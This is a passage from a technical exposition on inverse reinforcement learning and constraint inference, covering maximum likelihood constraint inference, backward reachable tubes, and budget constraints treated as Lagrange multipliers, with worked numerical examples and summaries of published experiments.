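Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that min-max and maximum likelihood give the same cost, up to shaping, if the data are unlimited. The same holds for a finite record if transitions are deterministic. When transitions are random, the two objectives differ by the average of the luck term, introduced earlier, over the record. This average vanishes only in the long run, and it makes the likelihood problem non-convex in general. If the candidates are all log-ratio costs, their soft values are zero, so the luck term is zero and both methods reduce to fitting the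 policy directly.

The earlier example of the gambling agent shows how luck affects the estimates. Suppose that the safe action costs 2 and that the gamble costs either nothing or an unknown amount x, with equal probability. In 100 choices, the agent gambles five times and loses once. Maximum likelihood uses the 5% frequency of gambling and gives x = 9.9. The min-max method instead matches the number of losses. An agent that gambles 2% of the time would be expected to lose once in 100 choices, so the method gives x = 11.8. This estimate is higher because the agent was lucky to lose only one of its five gambles, which the method treats as gambling less often.

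Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove how fast the min-max estimate improves with the number of recorded trajectories, n. They assume that:

- the task has a fixed length and the recorded trajectories are independent
- the cost is a weighted sum of d known features, and both the features and the weights are bounded
- every change in the weights changes the agent's behaviour
- n is large enough, with a higher threshold if some change in the weights barely affects behaviour.

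With high probability, the squared error in the weights then falls like 1/n. The KL divergence between the agent's trajectories and the predicted ones exceeds that of the best cost in the class by an amount that also falls like 1/n. Earlier results guaranteed only 1/√n for this kind of excess, so guaranteeing a tenfold improvement required a hundred times as much data instead of ten times. The new rate holds even if the agent doesn't visit every state or its true cost isn't in the class. If the true cost isn't in the class, the estimate converges to the best available fit. However, the error measure weights each direction by the curvature of the soft value, so the estimate can still have large errors for combinations of features that hardly affect behaviour.

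Inferring a cost may not help an engineer who only wants to copy the agent, because fitting a policy directly achieves the same rate when the policy has a comparably simple form. Inferring a cost has a statistical advantage when a few features describe the cost but the resulting policy is complicated.

If transitions are deterministic and the model is correct, no method can bring the squared error below a fixed multiple of βd/n, and min-max matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. If transitions are random, chance outcomes can increase min-max's error, as in the gamble. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect maximum likelihood to avoid this extra error, but its optimisation problem is non-convex, so a search may settle on the wrong cost. They leave open whether any method for random transitions is both statistically optimal and practical to compute.

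## Inferring forbidden states and actions

A driver may avoid a road because it is slow or because it is closed. A finite cost describes the slow road, since the driver will use it if the alternatives get bad enough. The closed road is a *hard constraint*, a set of states or actions that the agent must never enter or take. An observer infers such constraints from what we would expect the agent to do but it never does.

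### Constraints as infinite costs

We can write a hard constraint as an infinite cost on every forbidden state or action. A KL-regularised agent then never takes a forbidden action, and its behaviour changes elsewhere too.

Suppose that transitions are deterministic, the task ends after a fixed number of steps without discounting, and there are no other costs. The partition function then satisfies Z(s) = Σₐ π0(a|s) exp(−c(s,a)/β) Z(s'), as shown earlier. The exponential is zero for a forbidden step and one for any other, so

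Z(s) = Σ π0(a|s) Z(s'), where the sum is over the allowed actions,

and Z is one at the end of the task. The same recursion gives the chance that the reference policy gets from s to the end without a violation. Write h(s) for this chance. Then

V(s) = −β log h(s)

π*(a|s) = π0(a|s) h(s')/h(s) for every allowed action.

By Bayes' rule, the second line is the probability that the reference policy takes action a, given that it obeys the rule from now on. So we could reproduce the agent's behaviour by running the reference policy many times and discarding every run that breaks the rule.

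For example, a robot moves along a walkway with a drop at one end. At each step, the reference policy moves it one metre towards or away from the drop, with equal probability. The robot has four steps left.

| Distance from the drop | Chance that the reference complies | Soft value | Probability of moving away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 37.5% | 0.98β | 100% |
| 2 metres | 62.5% | 0.47β | 70% |
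| 3 metres | 87.5% | 0.13β | 57% |
| 4 metres | 93.8% | 0.06β | 53% |
| 5 metres | 100% | 0 | 50% |

The only forbidden step is the one over the edge, but the robot already favours moving away when it is four metres from the drop. An observer who used the log-ratio cost would infer a penalty of 0.51β for moving towards the drop from two metres, although that step is allowed. An inferred penalty can therefore appear well before the true boundary. An observer who can watch the last step before a deadline can identify the forbidden step, because with one step left the robot is indifferent everywhere except at one metre, where it still never steps off.

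### When outcomes are partly luck

Under random transitions, a hard constraint rules out every action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely the violation is. Suppose that one decision remains and that the reference policy takes each of two actions with a probability of 50%. One action is safe, and the other leads into the forbidden set with a probability of 1%. Any chance of an infinite cost makes the expected cost infinite, so the agent never takes the risky action. Conditioning the reference policy on compliance would instead discard only the 1% of risky runs that fail, so the probability of the risky action would fall from 50% to 49.7%.

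Conditioning fails here for the same reason that the trajectory formula failed for gambles. On a windy walkway, the conditioned model would predict that the robot walks along the edge and that the wind never blows towards the drop.

To get the right answer, write g(s) for exp(−V(s)/β). The soft Bellman equation becomes

g(s) = Σ π0(a|s) exp( E[log g(s')] ), where the sum is again over the allowed actions.

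The exponential of an average logarithm is a geometric mean, which is zero if any possible next state has g = 0. The chance of compliance h uses the arithmetic mean, so it is never smaller than g. If every action carries some risk, g is zero and all policies have an infinite cost. The observer then can't use the model to predict anything and has to assume that the agent tolerates some risk.

Randomness does no harm if the agent can steer against it directly, as in linearly solvable problems. *A class of stochastic control problems with state constraints* (De Angelis and Ekström, 2026) studies a system pushed continuously by noise, where a controller can push through the same channels at a cost equal to the square of the effort. If effort is the only cost, the lowest expected total is −2 log u, where u is the chance that the system would stay out of the forbidden set without steering. The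 optimal push grows without limit as the system approaches the boundary. For a particle on a line that must stay above zero for one more unit of time, the push is 0.11 at a distance of 2, 0.71 at a distance of 1 and about 10 at a distance of 0.1. Under optimal control, the system behaves like the unsteered one conditioned on staying out of the forbidden set, a construction called Doob's h-transform. For a related problem, *Beyond Fixed Horizons* (2025) proves that the cost of any other control exceeds the minimum by exactly the KL divergence between its process and the conditioned one.

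### Choosing the constraint that makes the record most likely

If the agent also has other costs, the unconstrained agent takes the place of the reference policy. Under deterministic transitions, the constrained agent behaves like the unconstrained one with every violating trajectory removed. If the violating trajectories had total probability F, each remaining trajectory becomes more likely by a factor of 1/(1−F), and the agent's soft value rises by −β log(1−F).

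*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) turns this into a method for an observer who already knows the costs. A constraint has a likelihood of zero if any demonstration violates it. Otherwise, it multiplies the likelihood of each demonstration by 1/(1−F), where F is the probability it removes. The best candidate is therefore the constraint that removes the most probability without ruling out any demonstration. If a set has F = 0.3 and 20 demonstrations all avoid it, forbidding the set makes the demonstrations (1/0.7)²⁰, or about 1,250, times more likely.

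An unconstrained agent would avoid this set 20 times in a row with a probability of 0.08%. The evidence is weaker than it looks if the observer chose the set after seeing the record, because out of 1,000 candidate sets with F = 0.3, we should expect about 0.8 to be empty by chance.

Maximising the likelihood without restriction would forbid everything that does not appear in the record. Scobee and Sastry instead add constraints one at a time, each forbidding a single state, action or feature. In each round, their algorithm computes how the agent would behave under the constraints found so far. It then calculates the share of trajectories that would touch each candidate at least once, discards the candidates that appear in the record, and forbids the remaining candidate with the largest share. Finding the best combination directly is a hard problem, but after i rounds this greedy search is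 guaranteed to remove at least 1 − ((i−1)/i)ⁱ of the probability that the best i constraints would remove. This bound is 75% for two constraints and never less than 63%.

The algorithm stops when another constraint would reduce the KL divergence between the recorded and predicted trajectories by no more than a threshold. Each constraint reduces that divergence by −log(1−F), so with Scobee and Sastry's threshold of 0.1, the algorithm accepts a constraint only if it removes at least 9.5% of the remaining trajectories. I think this rule is too insensitive to the amount of data. It would forbid a set with F = 0.1 after three demonstrations that avoided it, although an unconstrained agent would avoid the set in all three 73% of the time. If 1,000 demonstrations all avoided a set with F = 0.05, that would almost certainly not be a coincidence, but the rule still wouldn't forbid the set.

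In a 2019 simulation, agents crossed a 9-by-9 grid, trying to keep their paths short. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm correctly identified a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would rarely move that way anyway. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predictions closely matched the demonstrations, but many of the inferred constraints were false.

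Scobee and Sastry also tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They first inferred a cost from people crossing the empty room, rather than guessing one. The algorithm then detected the obstacle, but it marked only some of the cells the obstacle covered, because forbidding those already made the others unlikely to be visited. It also marked three cells that were free.

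Random transitions require a different likelihood. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) uses the causal model and computes each candidate's likelihood with the geometric-mean recursion, replacing π0 with the unconstrained agent's policy. It also allows *chance constraints*, which ban an action only if its probability of leading to a given state exceeds some tolerance. A tolerance of zero gives a hard constraint. The paper estimates the tolerance as the largest such probability among the expert's recorded actions, and raises it if any state would otherwise have no allowed action.

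In their 2021 simulation, moves on a grid went in a random wrong direction 10% of the time. By its fifth choice of constraint, the algorithm had recovered the true constraints in the area that the 100 demonstrations covered. Its sixth choice wrongly forbade a cell on the edge of that area, and it did not detect true constraints further out.

Scobee and Sastry suggest another way to handle random transitions if someone has kept only the successful runs. Risky moves never go wrong in such a record, so the observer should also remove the failures from the predicted transitions. Conditioning on compliance then correctly describes the record, though not how the agent decides.

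### What an absent action shows

Suppose the reference policy takes an action on a quarter of visits to some state, and the agent has not taken it in 1,000 visits. If its probability were p, it would be absent from the record with probability (1−p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% at p = 0.003. So we can say with 95% confidence that the agent takes the action less than 0.3% of the time. The policy formula then gives

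Q(s,a) − V(s) = β log( π0(a|s)/π(a|s) ) > β log(0.25/0.003) ≈ 4.4β.

At the driver's temperature of four minutes, the action is at least 18 minutes worse than V. Both a prohibition and a large finite cost satisfy this bound. If the true difference were 10β, the driver would take the action about once in 88,000 visits, and there would be a 99% chance of not seeing it in 1,000 visits. Its absence from the record is therefore only 1.01 times as likely under a prohibition as under a cost of that size.

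With n visits, the bound is about β log(nπ0/3), so ten times as many visits raise it by only 2.3β. If the reference policy takes an action less than 0.3% of the time, never seeing it in 1,000 visits is no evidence that the agent avoids it. This is why the missing diagonal move in the grid did not reveal the ban.

An agent may also never take an action because the reference policy gives it zero probability, and an observer cannot distinguish this from an infinite cost by behaviour alone. For example, a chess beginner who never castles may believe the move is illegal or may not know it exists, and their games would look the same in either case.

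An observer who can change the costs of the other actions can better test whether a missing action is forbidden or just costly. If the missing action is worse by 10β and we add 10β to the cost of every other action, the agent should take the missing one on about a fifth of visits, while an agent under a prohibition still never takes it. If the agent never takes the action, the test only raises the lower bound on its cost, because some larger finite cost would also explain the result. A single violation refutes a hard constraint, which is too strict in practice because one slip by the agent or one recording error gives a real constraint zero likelihood.

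The observer also has to know the other costs. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, so methods generally assume that the reward is known and look for the smallest set of constraints that fits the data. For instance, an observer who underestimates how tiring a hill is may wrongly conclude that the road over it is closed.

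### The point of no return

Even perfect data may not show where the forbidden set is. Consider a car that travels towards a wall at 20 metres per second and can slow down by at most 5 metres per second every second. It needs 40 metres to stop, so a careful driver at this speed is never closer to the wall than 40 metres, although the only forbidden event is hitting it. The data would look the same if the law banned driving at 20 metres per second within 40 metres of a wall.

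*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that this happens in general. The *failure set* contains the states where the agent has already broken the rule. The *backward reachable tube* also contains the states from which it cannot avoid breaking the rule. An agent that must stay out of the failure set must also stay out of the tube, so the two constraints permit the same behaviour. With a perfect solver and an entropy-regularised agent, constraint learning returns the tube. The agent never enters the tube but visits every state outside it with nonzero probability, so a classifier that compares its visits with those of an unconstrained agent identifies the tube exactly.

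Qadri and colleagues tested this with simulated cars that had to get around a circular obstacle despite disturbances. One car could change its speed and direction quickly, and the other was about half as agile. From roughly 200 demonstrations per car, the algorithm inferred a larger forbidden region for the less agile car, and both regions resembled the tubes that a numerical solver had computed. The agile car's tube nearly matched the obstacle itself. They argue that earlier researchers mostly studied agile systems, so their methods appeared to recover the true constraint.

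The difference matters for transfer, because the tube depends on the dynamics. If we fit the car with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, it needs only 25 metres to stop, but a controller with the old constraint would still keep 40 metres away. The log-ratio cost has the same problem when used in a new environment. Qadri and colleagues compare learning the tube to learning a value function instead of a reward.

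They also expect excessive caution when a constraint is transferred from a moderately agile system to a less agile one. I don't think this follows if the less agile system can do only a subset of what the other can. Any state that dooms the more agile car also dooms the less agile one, so forbidding those states rules out nothing the less agile car could safely have done. In the example, a controller that plans ahead with weak brakes and the 25-metre constraint will start braking at 40 metres, as it should.

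Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint under each of several dynamics and keeping only the states that every constraint forbids. The resulting set is closer to the failure set, but how close depends on the systems. If each car can do everything that the less agile ones can, the resulting set is the tube of the most agile car.

Engineers sometimes want the tube itself. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, use it to build a safety filter, which changes a controller's planned action as little as possible while keeping the system safe. They learn a constraint from safe demonstrations, use it to label simulated states as safe or unsafe, and train the filter on those labels. They then compare this filter with one trained on the true labels.

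| Simulated task | Learned labels: success | Learned labels: collisions | True labels: success | True labels: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that can move in any direction | 80.6% | 0% | 86.2% | 0% |
| Inverted pendulum | 99.8% | 0.2% | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Car with limited steering | 97.6% | 1.8% | 99.6% | 0.3% |
| Quadrotor | 77.2% | 17.1% | 98.0% | 1.5% |

The learned labels work nearly as well as the true ones except on the quadrotor, which has six state variables and only 60 demonstrations. Part of that gap comes from a shortcut that Yang and Sibai take to save computing time. Without it, the quadrotor succeeds 87.6% of the time and collides 9.3%. In the first task, the learned constraint marks open space far from the obstacle as unsafe, because the demonstrations all pass close to it. This does little harm to a robot that stays near the demonstrated routes, but it would be a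 serious error if the constraint were used as a map of where the robot may go.

### Learning without unsafe data

Many algorithms learn what is forbidden by letting an agent try things or by using records of others breaking the rules. Neither is acceptable if a violation means a crash. In *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) replace the unsafe data with imagined violations. They train a model of the dynamics on safe demonstrations, randomly change short stretches of the expert's actions, and predict the results. If a changed version would have earned more reward, including an estimate of later reward, they treat it as forbidden. They also penalise constraints under which the demonstrations would not satisfy the standard mathematical conditions for an optimum.

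The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the expert's trajectory is the best allowed one, but some alternative stretch, followed by the best allowed continuation, would have given a better total. If every step of that stretch were allowed, the expert could have done better by taking it, contradicting the assumption that its trajectory was the best allowed one. So at least one step of the stretch must be forbidden.

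This argument holds only if the expert is exactly optimal, and a KL-regularised agent is not optimal in that sense. The driver with a low tank drives on 27% of the time, although stopping is legal and four minutes better. An observer who applied the rule to an evening when the driver drove on would wrongly conclude that stopping was forbidden. For a KL-regularised agent, the observer has to consider how often the agent passes up the better option, which the factor 1/(1−F) measures.

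In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the true and inferred forbidden regions by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover together. Their method scored 0.71 on average, against 0.43 for a competing method that also received possibly unsafe data. Every method had to mark 15% of the maze as forbidden, so the comparison tests the location and shape of the inferred region more than its size.

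They also trained controllers for five simulated robots, using 50,000 recorded expert steps. The rival method received another 200,000 steps of lower-quality behaviour. The controllers trained with the new constraints had 35% to 97% fewer violations. For a four-legged robot, the average number of violating steps in a 1,000-step episode fell from 87.5 to 2.8, while its reward fell by a tenth. The method still requires a known reward, and the accuracy of the imagined alternatives depends on the learned dynamics, which become less reliable away from the demonstrations.

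### Choosing which demonstrations to request

A demonstration that avoids a region is evidence that the region is forbidden only if the agent might otherwise have gone there. When 30% of unconstrained trajectories would cross the region, 20 demonstrations that all avoid it are about 1,250 times more likely if the region is forbidden than if it is allowed. If we choose a start and a goal on opposite sides of the suspected region, so that 90% of unconstrained trajectories would cross it, three such demonstrations give a factor of 1,000.

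*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) automates this choice for experts who take short, smooth paths. Such a path touches an obstacle's boundary as it bends around it, and the conditions for an optimal path reveal where it touches and which way the boundary faces. The algorithm fits these contact points with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates an unknown function and the uncertainty of that estimate at every point. It draws several plausible boundaries from the model and finds the most uncertain point on each. It then picks a start and a goal for which the shortest allowed path should press against the obstacle at that point, requests the demonstration, and updates the model.

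For a simulated wheeled vehicle and three obstacle shapes, the algorithm correctly classified between 99.6% and 100% of test points as allowed or forbidden, while choosing starts and goals at random gave between 94.9% and 99.1%. For a simulated quadcopter, the figures were 99.2% and 94.2%. These percentages understate the difference, because most test points lie far from the obstacle's boundary, where both methods do well. On the hardest of the three shapes, the algorithm made about a twelfth as many errors as random selection, and the errors it avoided were mostly near the boundary. It also outperformed random selection on a physical robot arm with seven joints.

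## Inferring limits on expected cost

A hard constraint forbids an action, but many real rules are looser. For example, a factory may pollute up to the level in its permit, and a hospital may exceed its drug budget one month if it makes up for it in another. A *budget constraint* of this kind limits the expected total of some side cost, so the agent can still take any action, but can't take costly ones too often. An observer who doesn't know about the limit will mistake its effect on the agent's behaviour for a preference.

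### The price of a limit

Suppose a factory can make each batch with a clean process or a dirty one. The dirty process earns 2 more per batch, but a permit allows it for at most 75% of batches. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use these numbers in an abstract example from 2023, with a temperature of 1 and a uniform reference policy. The factory would choose the dirty process 88% of the time without this limit, but chooses it exactly 75% of the time under the permit.

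In problems with many states, it helps to treat the agent as choosing its occupancy measure μ(s,a) instead of its policy. Write Ψ(s,a) for the side cost and b for the limit. Apart from a common factor of 1/(1−γ), the agent minimises

F(μ) = Σ μ(s,a) ( c(s,a) + β log( π(a|s)/π0(a|s) ) ), subject to Σ μ(s,a)Ψ(s,a) ≤ b,

where π(a|s) is μ(s,a) divided by the total share of time in state s. The shares also have to be consistent with the transition law. If ν(s) is the probability of starting in s, then

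Σₐ μ(s,a) = (1−γ)ν(s) + γ Σ μ(s',a')P(s|s',a').

These conditions and the limit are both linear in μ. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that F is strictly convex in μ, so the problem has exactly one solution.

We can now replace the limit with a price. For any ξ ≥ 0, let G(ξ) be the minimum of F(μ) + ξ(Σ μΨ − b) over all occupancy measures, including those that break the limit. Since ξb is a constant, this is an ordinary KL-regularised problem with cost c + ξΨ. The added term is never positive for a policy within the limit, so G(ξ) can't exceed the lowest F that such policies achieve. If some policy stays strictly below the limit, convexity guarantees that the two are equal at some ξ*. Writing μ* for the solution of the constrained problem, we get

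F(μ*) = G(ξ*) ≤ F(μ*) + ξ*(Σ μ*Ψ − b) ≤ F(μ*).

These quantities must therefore all be equal, so μ* is also optimal for an agent with no limit and cost c + ξ*Ψ, and either ξ* is zero or the agent uses its whole budget. ξ* is the *Lagrange multiplier* of the limit.

The factory chooses the dirty process 75% of the time, so the odds are 3 to 1, which correspond to an advantage of log 3, or 1.10. The multiplier ξ accounts for the rest of the true advantage of 2, so it is 2 − 1.10 = 0.90. It also measures the value of a looser permit, so allowing one more percentage point is worth about 0.009 per batch. In larger problems, an analyst can find ξ by raising it until the expected side cost falls to the limit. This works because the side cost is the derivative of the soft value with respect to ξ and never increases as ξ rises.

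The KL penalty is needed for this equivalence. Without it, the factory's multiplier would be 2, which would make both processes equally good. An agent with this multiplier in its objective, instead of the permit's limit, could then run the dirty process every time, which the permit forbids.

As the limit tightens, ξ rises. It would be 6.6 if the permit allowed the dirty process for only 1% of batches, and it grows without bound as the limit approaches zero. A hard constraint is a limit of exactly zero, which no finite ξ is large enough to enforce.

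### What a limit hides

An observer who knows Ψ and b but not the agent's cost can work backwards. The observed policy is optimal for the cost c + ξΨ without a limit, so this sum must equal the log-ratio cost plus a shaping term. With several limits, each has its own multiplier, and the compatible costs are

c(s,a) = −β log( π(a|s)/π0(a|s) ) + h(s) − γE[h(s')] − Σᵢ ξᵢΨᵢ(s,a),

where h is any function of the state and every ξᵢ is zero or positive. A multiplier can be positive only if its limit is *active*, meaning that the agent uses all of that budget. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that every compatible cost has this form and that every cost of this form is compatible. They state the theorem for rewards, where the multiples of the side costs are added instead of subtracted.

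The converse also holds. If the agent had a cost of this form and switched to another policy within the limits, its penalised total would not fall. The side costs with active budgets could not rise, because the agent had already used those budgets in full. So its own total, without the penalties, would not fall.

An observer who knows about the factory's permit can conclude only that the dirty process earns at least 1.10 more. The figure could be 2 or 200, since the permit would hold the factory at 75% either way. An observer who doesn't know about the permit will infer exactly 1.10. If the regulator then abolishes the permit, this observer will predict no change, but the factory will go to 88%.

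A limit can even make it impossible to tell from a policy which state the agent prefers. Suppose the two-room agent starts in L, and a rule limits its discounted share of time there to 28%. If it heads for R with probability 0.8 from either room, it exactly reaches this limit. Without the rule, and with costs that depend only on the state, we inferred that a step in L costs 1.54 more than a step in R. With the rule, the difference could be any number up to 1.54. A difference of zero (ξ = 1.54) would mean that the agent doesn't care which room it is in, and a difference of −1 (ξ = 2.54) would mean that it prefers L and only the rule keeps it from spending more time there.

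A limit that the agent doesn't reach has no effect on its behaviour. If the permit allowed the dirty process for 95% of batches, the factory would choose it for 88% of batches, the same as with no permit. Nobody could tell from any record of its choices that the permit exists, and the limit would matter only if dirty production later became more profitable.

### Telling a penalty from a limit

Three factories could produce the same record. The first earns only 1.10 more per batch from the dirty process. The second earns 2 more but pays a tax of 0.90 on the emissions of each dirty batch. The third also earns 2 more but has a permit that limits its total emissions. To tell them apart, we have to change their circumstances. The table gives the share of dirty batches after each change, with the tax rate per unit of emissions and the permitted total held fixed.

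| Change | Weaker preference | Tax | Permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Dirty process earns 2 more than before | 96% | 96% | 75% |
| Dirty process earns 1 less than before | 52% | 52% | 73% |
| Temperature falls to 0.5 | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| Each dirty batch emits twice as much | 75% | 55% | 38% |
| Each dirty batch emits half as much | 75% | 82% | 88% |

When the dirty process earns 4 more than the clean one instead of 2, the factory with a permit doesn't change its behaviour, because its multiplier rises from 0.90 to 2.90 and cancels the increase. The taxed factory pays the same rate as before, so it now uses the dirty process 96% of the time. Changing profits can distinguish a limit from a tax, but distinguishing a tax from a weaker preference requires changing the emissions.

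A limit on a total also links decisions that are otherwise unrelated. Suppose half the orders are for paint and half for glue, and the permit covers both. At first the factory uses the dirty process for 75% of each. If the dirty process then earns 2 more on paint alone, the factory uses it for 91% of paint orders and only 59% of glue orders, although nothing about glue has changed. Under a tax, the share for paint would rise to 96% and the share for glue would stay at 75%. An observer can look for this link between paint and glue without knowing the size of the limit.

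The starting point matters for the same reason. An agent with a fixed cost acts the same way in a given state wherever it started. But the agent that doesn't care which room it is in and may spend at most 28% of its time in L heads for R 80% of the time if it starts in L, and only 69% of the time if it starts in R, because starting in R leaves more of its allowed time in L for later.

### Ignoring a known limit

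Since a limited agent behaves like a penalised one, an engineer could ignore the limit and infer the penalised cost with an ordinary method. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour warn that the candidate costs must then be flexible enough to include the penalty, and that the inferred cost will be wrong once the limit changes.

They tested this in 2023 on a grid of 36 cells, where moves succeeded 90% of the time. The expert earned a reward in two cells and could spend at most 2% of its discounted time in each of two rectangles. The algorithms received the expert's exact occupancy measure, so there was no sampling error. One set of candidate costs had a feature for each of the 20 edge cells and passed the rank test for unique costs. The other had a feature for each of the 36 cells and failed the test. The table gives the share of time that the resulting agent spent on the wrong states and actions, which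 is half the distance they report between the agent's occupancy measure and the expert's.

| Method | Features | Same limits | Limits removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts for the limits | 20 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| Accounts for the limits | 36 | under 0.001% | 1% |
| Ignores the limits | 20 | 5% | 12% |
| Ignores the limits | 36 | 0.5% | 14% |

With 36 features, ignoring the limits gave a close match while the limits stayed in place, because the cost could include a penalty for every restricted cell. When the limits were removed, the penalty remained in the cost and the agent did worst of all. With 20 features, the cost couldn't represent the penalty accurately, so the agent was wrong even before the limits were removed.

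In a further test with between 10 and 10,000 recorded trajectories, the error in the policy shrank towards zero with more data when the method accounted for the limits, but stayed large when it ignored them. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour attribute the large error to their bound on the size of the cost, which left too little room for the penalty. A bound that favours costs with few nonzero entries gave a much more accurate cost than one that does not, whether or not the method accounted for the limits, because the true reward was zero almost everywhere.

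### A separate constraint or a corrected cost

Engineers often face the reverse problem. They know what the task is but not what the expert is careful to avoid. Rearranging the theorem for a single limit gives

ξΨ(s,a) = −β log( π(a|s)/π0(a|s) ) + h(s) − γE[h(s')] − c(s,a),

so an observer who knows c can recover the product of the multiplier and the side cost, up to shaping. The observer can't recover the two factors separately. The factory's 0.90 could be a side cost of 1 with a multiplier of 0.90 and a limit of 0.75, or a side cost of 0.9 with a multiplier of 1 and a limit of 0.675. Researchers disagree about whether to infer a constraint and recompute the multiplier for each new task, or to treat the product as a correction to the cost.

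Scobee and Sastry argue for separating constraints from the reward because a simple reward with a set of constraints often describes behaviour more briefly than one complicated reward. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, add that the main task is often easy to write as a reward, while the constraints are often hard to express as mathematical functions. In their example, a simulated agent takes the shorter of two bridges, but in the real world a lion is sitting on it. The expert takes the longer route, and the agent should infer from this that the short bridge is off limits for some reason.

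Their method extends Scobee and Sastry's likelihood to continuous states and actions and doesn't require a known transition law. A neural network assigns each state-action pair a number between zero and one, where one means allowed. The algorithm trains an agent on the known reward under the current constraint, compares its trajectories with the expert's, and adjusts the network to lower the values of pairs that the agent visits and the expert avoids. An extra term discourages unnecessary prohibitions.

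Anwar and colleagues aim to learn hard constraints, but their algorithm solves a budget problem. The network never outputs exactly one, so every policy has some side cost and a limit of zero would rule them all out. They therefore set a very small positive limit, which the algorithm enforces by adjusting a multiplier. In their 2020 experiments, the learned constraints also worked for agents with different bodies or different rewards. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) drops the restriction to hard constraints. It recovers limits that an agent meets on average over an episode, and its tests include recorded highway driving.

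These methods have to search over the constraint, the multiplier and the agent's policy at once. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the search over the multiplier is often redundant. If all positive multiples of every candidate side cost are also candidates, the algorithm can absorb the multiplier into the side cost. The problem then becomes ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with part of the cost already known.

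They compared the approaches on five simulated robots, most of which had to stay on one side of a line. They scored each method by the reward a robot collected before its first violation and by the share of episodes with a violation. A basic version of the simpler method had significantly fewer violations than the established three-level method on three of four summary statistics. After they added a penalty on the side cost of the expert's own trajectories and made two changes to stabilise training, it also collected significantly more reward on all four. When 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations contained violations, both methods kept violations near zero, but the simpler one collected clearly more reward only at 20%.

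The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the multiplier, because the two methods used different algorithms to train the robots' policies. When Hugessen and colleagues rebuilt the three-level method with their own training algorithm, it performed poorly. Results also varied a lot between runs. Hugessen and colleagues therefore conclude only that the simpler approach can compete with the three-level method.

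Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, accept that the correction is easier to learn but argue that it is less safe to reuse. They derive upper bounds on the number of samples each approach needs for a given accuracy when the observer samples all states and actions evenly. The bound for a separate constraint is larger by a factor that includes 1/(1−γ)², which is 100 at γ = 0.9. They say this is because the observer has to estimate which unused actions would have earned more than the expert's, since only those must be violations. Upper bounds can't prove that inferring a constraint has to take more data, but the correction also converged faster in their experiments.

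Their main objection is that a correction that fits the expert's behaviour in one environment can fail in another. In one example, a robot can reach its goal by a direct path through a forbidden cell or by a detour. The goal is worth 10, and γ is 0.7. A correction of −3 in the forbidden cell makes the direct path worth 1.9 and the detour 2.4, so the robot takes the detour, as the expert does. In the new environment, the goal is worth 20 and some moves are random. The direct path is now worth 6.8 and the detour 4.0, so the robot takes the direct path. A correction of −10 would have fitted the expert equally well and kept the robot out of the cell in both environments. A large enough reward can still outweigh any finite correction, but not a ban.

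Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in four grid worlds. They raised the reward at the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15 and doubled the rate of random moves from 5% to 10%. Agents with the corrected reward entered forbidden cells in the new environments, while agents with the inferred constraint learned to avoid them and earned about as much as the expert. On a simulated two-legged robot, the corrected reward failed after they raised rewards by just 10% and added noise to the observations.

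They also tested a budget constraint, which set a small positive limit on the total side cost. The corrected reward kept the agent within the limit when the goal was worth up to 1.4 times its original value, but failed at 1.6 times and above. The inferred constraint kept the agent within the limit at every value up to twice the original. This is what we would expect from the factory example, since a fixed price doesn't rise with the profit from breaking the rule.

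An inferred budget constraint can still fail if the transition law changes. In another of their examples, a shortcut has a true side cost of 1 and the limit is 0.8, after adjusting for discounting. An inferred side cost of 0.85 also rules out the shortcut, so the expert's behaviour can't show that this estimate is too low. If the move into the costly cell then succeeds only 90% of the time, the inferred side cost falls to 0.765, which is within the limit, while the true one is still above it at 0.9. The ambiguity arises because this expert is deterministic and leaves part of its budget unused. A KL-regularised expert under an active limit would use the whole budget, so the observer could take the expert's total cost as the limit.

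The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Hugessen and colleagues say that an engineer can use the learned function as a side cost in a new task and compute a new multiplier there, so nothing is lost. Yue and colleagues test carrying over a fixed correction instead, so their experiments don't count against this proposal. In the factory, an engineer who learned a correction of 0.90 could treat it as a side cost with a limit of 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675. If the profit from the dirty process doubled, the new multiplier would bring the factory back to 75%. The engineer only has to record the expert's total side cost along with the correction.

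Neither group's experiments show which treatment is right for a given expert, because all the simulated experts were given constraints. If the factory actually pays a tax, the fixed correction correctly predicts 96% after the profit doubles, while the method that recomputes the multiplier predicts 75%. An engineer who cares only about safety may prefer to err in this direction, but an economist forecasting emissions would not.

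### Learning from several tasks

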